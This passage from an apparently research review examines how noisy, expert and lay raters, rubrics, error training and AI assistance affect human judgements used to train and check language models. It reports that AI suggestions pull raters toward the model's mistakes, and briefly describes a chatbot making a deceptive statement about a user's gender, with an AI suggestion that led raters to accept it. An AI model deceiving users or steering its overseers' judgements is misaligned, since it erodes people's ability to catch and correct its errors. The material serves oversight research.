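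Real errors are rarely spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that they depend on the item, with raters disagreeing more on complex or ambiguous prompts. An average error rate therefore doesn't show whether more data would help, just as equal hit rates didn't show the difference between the two pools of raters in the first section.

Human labels can even be wrong more often than right. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that two sets of human preferences about a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen contradicted the task's true reward in 55% and 60% of comparisons, while random guessing would contradict it in about half. The raters may have been judging something the reward didn't measure, such as how natural the movement looked.

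### Raters who are good at different things

A single β for each rater is still too simple if a pharmacist judges drug doses well and tax advice badly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on the comparison as well as the rater. They simulated four raters, each reliable in a different region of a task, and trained systems to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simulated figure walk. They tested two ways of assigning each comparison, either to a random rater or to the most reliable one available.

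| | Pole balancing: average reward | Walking: average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random rater | 396 | 259 |
| Best rater for each comparison | 756 | 890 |

The walking result is clear, but the pole-balancing result is less clear because scores varied by more than 300 points from run to run and each version had only five runs.

Some comparisons fell outside every rater's specialty. Choosing comparisons between similar behaviours made these less common, but the chosen comparisons were also less informative, which lowered the average reward in pole balancing to 580. The average rose to 794 when Daniels-Koch and Freedman also favoured comparisons for which several copies of the reward model made different predictions. A developer faces the same problem with a question about the tax treatment of medical expenses, which neither a physician nor a tax lawyer may be able to judge alone.

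The simulation gave the system each rater's exact reliability on each comparison, which no developer knows. Later work has tried to estimate this reliability from the ratings. Ghiasvand and colleagues extended their method to estimate a separate reliability for each rater on each of three question sets. With simulated raters who were each good at only one set, their largest model scored 61%, compared with 55% when it ignored who gave each label and 65% with correct labels. Hosseini and colleagues describe a method by Czempin and colleagues that learns how expertise varies with context but relies on a trusted subset of the data to choose the final model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, notes that many models still assume a rater's expertise is the same in every context.

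A developer with such estimates can choose whom to ask before collecting a rating, instead of weighting the rating afterwards. Freedman and colleagues designed a system that chooses when to ask for feedback and from whom, given each rater's reliability and price. In simulations of a service that recommends research papers, the system learned more accurately what was useful when it chose the rater than when the rater was picked at random.

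A less reliable rater is sometimes the better one to ask. Suppose the system knows that application papers are better than benchmark papers but not whether they lead by one point or three. A perfect expert picks the application paper every time in both cases. A rater with a β of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time if the gap is one point and 82% if it is three, so that rater's error rate indicates the size of the gap. This helps only if the rater is moderately noisy. In the paper's example, the noisy professor has a β of 0.01, and it would take tens of thousands of answers to tell the two gaps apart. The method also requires mistakes to become rarer as the gap grows, and mistakes caused by a misconception do not follow that pattern.

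Studying these questions with real people requires experts and lay raters to judge the same items. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes one such dataset, MultiPref, which contains 10,461 pairs of AI responses to 5,323 prompts. Four people from a pool of 227 judged each pair: two with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers. They said which response was better overall and which was more helpful, truthful and harmless, and whether their preference was clear or slight. The dataset also records how long they took.

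With two raters from each group, researchers can check whether experts agree with one another more than they agree with crowd workers. But MultiPref's official labels come from a majority vote, which is tied when both experts prefer one response and both crowd workers prefer the other, even though expertise should matter most in these cases. Using the accuracies from the voting example would give the experts a combined weight of 3.47 and the crowd workers 0.81, but a developer would need to measure the raters' actual accuracies before using such weights.

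### Giving confident judgements more weight

Confidence is an easy substitute for an accuracy estimate, because raters can report it with every judgement. If raters' stated confidence matches how often they are right, the log-odds rule gives a vote at 90% confidence a weight of 2.20 and a vote at 60% a weight of 0.41, so one vote at 90% rightly outweighs five at 60%.

The rule is very sensitive to overconfidence. Someone who claims to be 95% sure but is right only 60% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 instead of 0.41, about seven times what it should be. Among the Czech readers who got no feedback, the most confident votes were wrong so often that they should have counted against the chosen answer.

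UK AISI treats confidence weighting as an open question for alignment and distinguishes two versions. A developer can give less weight to a rater's hesitant choices, or to raters who are poorly calibrated. The results for medical residents described earlier favour the first approach over trusting the raters who are most confident on average.

The evidence from preference data is modest. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref with added information about how strong each preference was, then tested them on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the earlier test. Ordinary training scored 52.6%. Using raters' own reports of a clear or slight preference raised the score to 53.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the agreement among the four raters raised it to 55.6%, but required four ratings per pair instead of the one used in ordinary training. Treating quick answers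 as strong preferences lowered the score to 47.2%, perhaps because raters also spent time answering the other questions.

A "clear" preference is not quite the same as a confident one. A rater may be certain that one answer is slightly better, or suspect that it is much better. If forms asked about size and confidence separately, a developer could use the size of the preference to set the gap between scores and the confidence to set how much weight the judgment gets.

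Developers can correct for overconfidence by testing raters on items with known answers. If a rater's "very sure" judgements are right 70% of the time, each should get a weight of 0.85 (the log odds of being right), whatever confidence the rater stated. But the weight has to be estimated on the same kind of item it will be applied to. A rater who is very sure and usually right about arithmetic may be just as sure that a popular medical myth is true, and a weight learned from arithmetic would count that mistake too heavily.

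## Can rubrics, training or AI assistance make up for missing expertise?

All three can make up for some missing expertise. A rubric lists what to check, training shows raters where a model tends to fail, and AI assistance supplies facts and arguments they lack. The evidence is most encouraging for rubrics and least encouraging for AI assistance, because raters who see a model's suggestions tend to repeat its mistakes.

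### What a rubric replaces

An expert judging an answer has to know what a good answer should contain, then check whether this one contains it. An expert-written rubric provides that knowledge in advance. Suppose someone with failing kidneys asks a chatbot about painkillers. Without a rubric, a lay rater can judge the reply by little except how it reads. A rubric might list two things the rater can check without medical knowledge: whether the reply warns against ibuprofen, which can harm failing kidneys, and whether it tells the person to speak to a doctor.

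A rubric can make up for missing expertise only if its criteria contain the expert's knowledge. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, split the overall judgement of advice on diet and mental health into narrower questions, such as which of two responses discussed allergens more accurately. That question directs a rater's attention to allergens, but the rater still has to know which foods contain them. A criterion such as "says that tahini contains sesame" removes that requirement.

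A rubric mostly replaces knowledge of what to look for, and a very specific one also replaces some factual knowledge. It should help most with omissions, which experts often fail to mention. For example, inexperienced reviewers who used a checklist on medical trial reports caught far more missing information than the journals' usual reviewers.

### Do graders with rubrics match experts?

Most of the recent evidence comes from AI models, rather than lay people, grading with a rubric. For comparison, AI judges without a rubric in an older study by Szymanski and colleagues agreed with dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and with clinical psychologists' 64% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

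Models seem to grade better when experts have written the criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts and three AI models marked whether responses to 101 tasks met each criterion. The experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.59. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well (0.60 and 0.61), while Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse (0.54).

These figures show that some models can apply an expert's criteria about as consistently as another expert can, but not that the criteria cover everything that matters. The kappa of 0.59 is also well short of perfect agreement, so the criteria left room for interpretation.

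Rubrics may help even when no expert writes them by hand. *ResearchQA* (2025) took its rubric criteria from survey articles in 75 research fields. When given these rubrics, model judges disagreed with experts substantially less often about which of two answers was better. The experts agreed with one another 84% of the time, which is a reasonable limit on how well any judge could match them.

In the emotional support study described earlier, Chi and colleagues had two model judges rate three specific behaviours, such as comforting the user. The judges' agreement with the average of two clinically trained raters ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. These figures don't show that the models judged better than the clinical raters, because the average of two people's ratings is steadier than either person's alone.

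Results on students' work are less favourable. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that models tended to agree slightly more with human assessors when the models scored each criterion separately, but the assessors almost always agreed more with one another than with the models. The models also agreed with each other much more than with the assessors. A developer who checked only whether a panel of models agreed could therefore mistake similarities in how the models score for accuracy.

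*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) took groups of people who had graded answers by economics and medical students, and replaced one or two of the graders with language models. The best models maintained or raised agreement within the group, but most combinations of model and prompt lowered it. The study did not measure whether the models' ratings were correct.

The nearest evidence on lay people comes from translation. Bilingual assessors came fairly close to professional translators when both used the same detailed protocol, which resembled MQM. But because they were bilingual, these assessors already had much of the knowledge they needed. A direct test would have experts and lay raters judge the same AI answers using the same expert-written rubric, and a second group of lay raters judge those answers without it.

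Even a good rubric can become less useful as the model learns from it, because training mostly removes the errors that raters catch. Experts would have to keep reading answers that pass the rubric and add criteria for the errors it misses.

### Teaching people where models fail

Teaching people about a model's mistakes is meant to replace experience with that model. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues grouped the cases that a model got wrong, generated a description of each group, and taught people the descriptions. The lessons made people more accurate when an image-recognition model assisted them, but not when GPT-3.5-turbo helped them answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated three possible reasons for the failure in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

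One possibility was that the model's errors had no pattern worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues used two measures to decide whether a group of questions was worth a warning:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

Warning people about a group prevents few mistakes if the group has low coverage, and makes them distrust many correct answers if it has a low error ratio. The researchers required an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model gets at least one in three of the group's questions wrong. Useful patterns existed. In MMLU's health questions, for instance, two subjects met the requirement and together accounted for 36.7% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors.

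Another possibility was that the descriptions were inaccurate. To test this, the researchers scored several automatic methods from 1 to 5 on how well their descriptions matched known patterns. The method from the 2023 study averaged 3.25 at best, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. Simply giving GPT-4o the model's mistakes and asking it what they had in common usually worked better.

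The earlier study may also have measured the wrong thing by counting how many questions people got right with the model's help. A person can learn that GPT-3.5-turbo is unreliable on a topic and correctly distrust its answer, but still not know the right one. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people only whether they would use the model for each question, and checked whether they had anticipated its failures.

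Twenty participants judged 20 questions, learned the patterns described in the 2023 study, then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). But no control group saw the questions twice without the lesson, so seeing them again may have caused some of the gain. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the taught patterns. Participants may have inferred that the model was safe to use where no warning applied, but seeing the questions again could also explain this increase.

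The lesson raised participants' accuracy from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but lowered it from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. The researchers think people applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not fit. The study recruited mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because crowd workers in a pilot had misunderstood instructions and written nonsensical explanations. Crowd workers might therefore learn less.

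As models improve, raters may have fewer error patterns to learn. On a set of school mathematics problems, five skills met the requirement for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one skill met it for GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2% of its errors. If GPT-4o got 100 problems wrong, a rater who had learned that one pattern perfectly would distrust only about 11 of those answers, along with up to 22 correct ones.

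This kind of training is therefore most useful when raters can pass a suspicious answer to an expert. A lay rater can learn that a model's tax calculations are unreliable, but a tax adviser still has to work out whether a particular calculation is right.

### An early success for AI assistance

AI assistance seems to offer what rubrics and training lack, since a rater can ask about anything. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested a simple version in which people without specialist knowledge talked to an imperfect language model before answering hard questions. This setup is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of experts who can check the result. The assisted participants did better than both the model alone and unassisted people on MMLU and a reading comprehension test.

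Bowman and colleagues suggested that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and offered a simpler explanation for the MMLU results, that people relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Consistent with this, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6 among those who answered incorrectly. A repeat of the experiment showed a larger difference, 3.6 compared with 5.8.

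A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without catching any mistake in the model's reasoning. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and would have to guess the rest, while the model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person scores 47.5%. With this strategy, they score 30% + 70% × 0.75 = 82.5%, which is 7.5 percentage points more than the model. If the model improves to 95%, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points, and it disappears once the model answers correctly every question the person knows.

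The reanalysis is only suggestive, because people probably send more messages about questions they find hard, which would also link long conversations to wrong answers. The reanalysis also doesn't explain the success on reading comprehension, where the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy.

### The same idea with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. In their first study, 192 people answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. An OpenAI model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants gave an initial answer, talked to the model for as long as they liked, then answered again.

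Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. On the 192 questions that the model first got wrong, participants were right 72 times, or 37.5%. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced the answer together from them, or both. This shows that some lay people can question a model usefully, but looking for contradictions won't work when a model gives a wrong answer without contradicting itself.

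Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation began. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the others' 69%. They were more accurate than the others when the model's original answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their Brier scores were slightly worse, probably because they had less confidence in a model that was usually right.

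The second study gave people more time, more money and access to the web. Its 106 freelance participants each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For every question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

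| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, then web research (control group) | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then web research | 73% | 6 points |
| Web research only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |

The research questions did not help, perhaps because too few of them were good. Experts thought only about 40% were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave, participants who received the questions did slightly worse than those who didn't. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

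Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who finds a page that confirms one step of the model's argument may come to trust the conclusion, even though another step is wrong.

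The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers did about as well on average as those who saw them. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main groups, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, since their true average could easily be nine points higher or lower. But the pattern suggests that seeing the model's answer moves people's accuracy closer to the model's, which helps the weakest raters and holds back the strongest.

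### Critiques and suggested labels

A model can also criticise an answer instead of defending it. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that a model called CriticGPT helped people find bugs in AI-written code. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as mixed, because people with the critic's help did better than people without it but no better than the critic alone.

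In a later study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists commented on AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Some said the AI made good points that every human reviewer had missed. One thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters but that the human reviews made points that only years of experience could provide. These are selected comments on criticisms that the scientists considered correct, so they don't show how often the AI was right.

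When several raters read the same critique, it would be a mistake to treat their ratings as independent opinions. In a test reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped people see the paper's true quality, or it may have anchored their ratings. With only one paper and four raters, the test is too small to tell which.

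A larger experiment shows how this can distort a test of the model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers labelled the themes of quotations from community conversations. When five people labelled a quotation without help, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them.

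The researchers then used the majority's labels as an answer key to test GPT-4. It scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels were the same both times. The workers were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident. The task was subjective, so the unaided majority wasn't necessarily right. Even so, a developer who used the assisted labels would rate the model much higher than a developer who used the unaided ones.

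### Why a better average can hide lost corrections

Shi and colleagues ran the largest test of whether people and AI can correct each other's mistakes. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 items, which included factual questions, reasoning puzzles, possible deception by AI models and unsafe instructions to household robots. Each item had a known answer. Three people judged each item without help, three others saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three more worked with Gemini 3 Flash. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

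Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, so a developer who could always choose the right source would reach 78.0% (65.3% + 12.7%). The two models' mistakes overlapped more with each other than with people's, so a human committee complemented Sonnet better than Gemini did. The potential gain may be smaller on ordinary outputs, because the researchers chose tasks that both people and models found difficult.

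Sonnet gave raters three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the raters. The table converts the published percentages into results per 1,000 items. It lists the unaided committees twice because Sonnet and Gemini got different items wrong.

| | Committee right overall | Right where the model was right | Right where the model was wrong |
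|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with Sonnet** | | | |
| Unaided | 625 | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 617 | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 |
| **Compared with Gemini** | | | |
| Unaided | 625 | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 645 | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 |

Sonnet's suggestions barely changed overall accuracy, and Gemini's help improved it modestly. But accuracy fell on the items each model got wrong, from 36.7% to 20.6% for committees given Sonnet's suggestions and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help.

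A developer already has the model's answers, so a committee adds value only on items that it gets right and the model gets wrong. With Gemini's help, committees gained 72 correct answers on items Gemini got right but lost 52 on items Gemini got wrong. Sonnet's suggestions had a similar effect and lowered the ceiling, the share of items that either the committee or the model answered correctly, from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

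These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions in separate studies, and it isn't clear from their records that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. "Wrong" here refers to the answer a model gave on its own, which was not always the advice raters saw. The losses are large, similar for both kinds of assistance, and consistent with Recchia and colleagues' finding about confidence, but a randomised experiment would be more convincing.

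One of the study's examples shows how a suggestion can mislead raters. A chatbot answered a question about eating disorders in a way that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly judged the second statement deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included that reading, but also the argument that the chatbot had truthfully said it didn't know. Two of the three assisted raters chose that argument.

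### When assistance helps

The effect of assistance depended heavily on the task. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when laws or medical evidence call for treating groups of people differently. Most lay people don't know the relevant rules, so the assistance filled a gap in their knowledge. But on the 58 questions that the researchers had set aside for testing, the assisted committees did no better than the models alone. They scored 69% with Sonnet's suggestions, compared with 84% for Sonnet alone, and 72% with Gemini's subtasks, the same as Gemini alone.

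On factual questions that required a web search, committees were much less accurate when they saw Sonnet's suggestions. Unaided committees were right on 80.4% of the test questions, compared with 53.3% for those that saw Sonnet's suggestions and 76.7% for those that had Gemini's help. Neither assistant could search the web, so both answered from memory. Raters who would otherwise have looked up the answer may have chosen one of the three suggested answers instead, although nobody recorded who used the web. On questions about cultural knowledge, all three conditions scored between 71% and 73%.

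A developer could instead keep people's judgements separate and decide afterwards whether to trust the committee or the model on each item. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources. Even when they picked the best decision rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than with the better source alone. To combine people and AI successfully, a developer therefore needs both independent judgements and a reliable way to tell who is right.

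AI assistance might preserve more corrections if it gave lay raters facts to work with and left the conclusion to them. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and other evidence without the model's verdict.

The other change is to ask raters for their own judgement before they see any advice. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did this and still became more confident in wrong answers, but many of their first estimates were probably little more than guesses. An initial judgement may protect raters more when they know enough to have a real opinion, as a physician would about a diagnosis.

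Developers who try either change should include items the model is known to get wrong and report raters' accuracy on them separately. Assistance that raises raters' overall accuracy but lowers their accuracy on those items makes them less useful as a check on the model.
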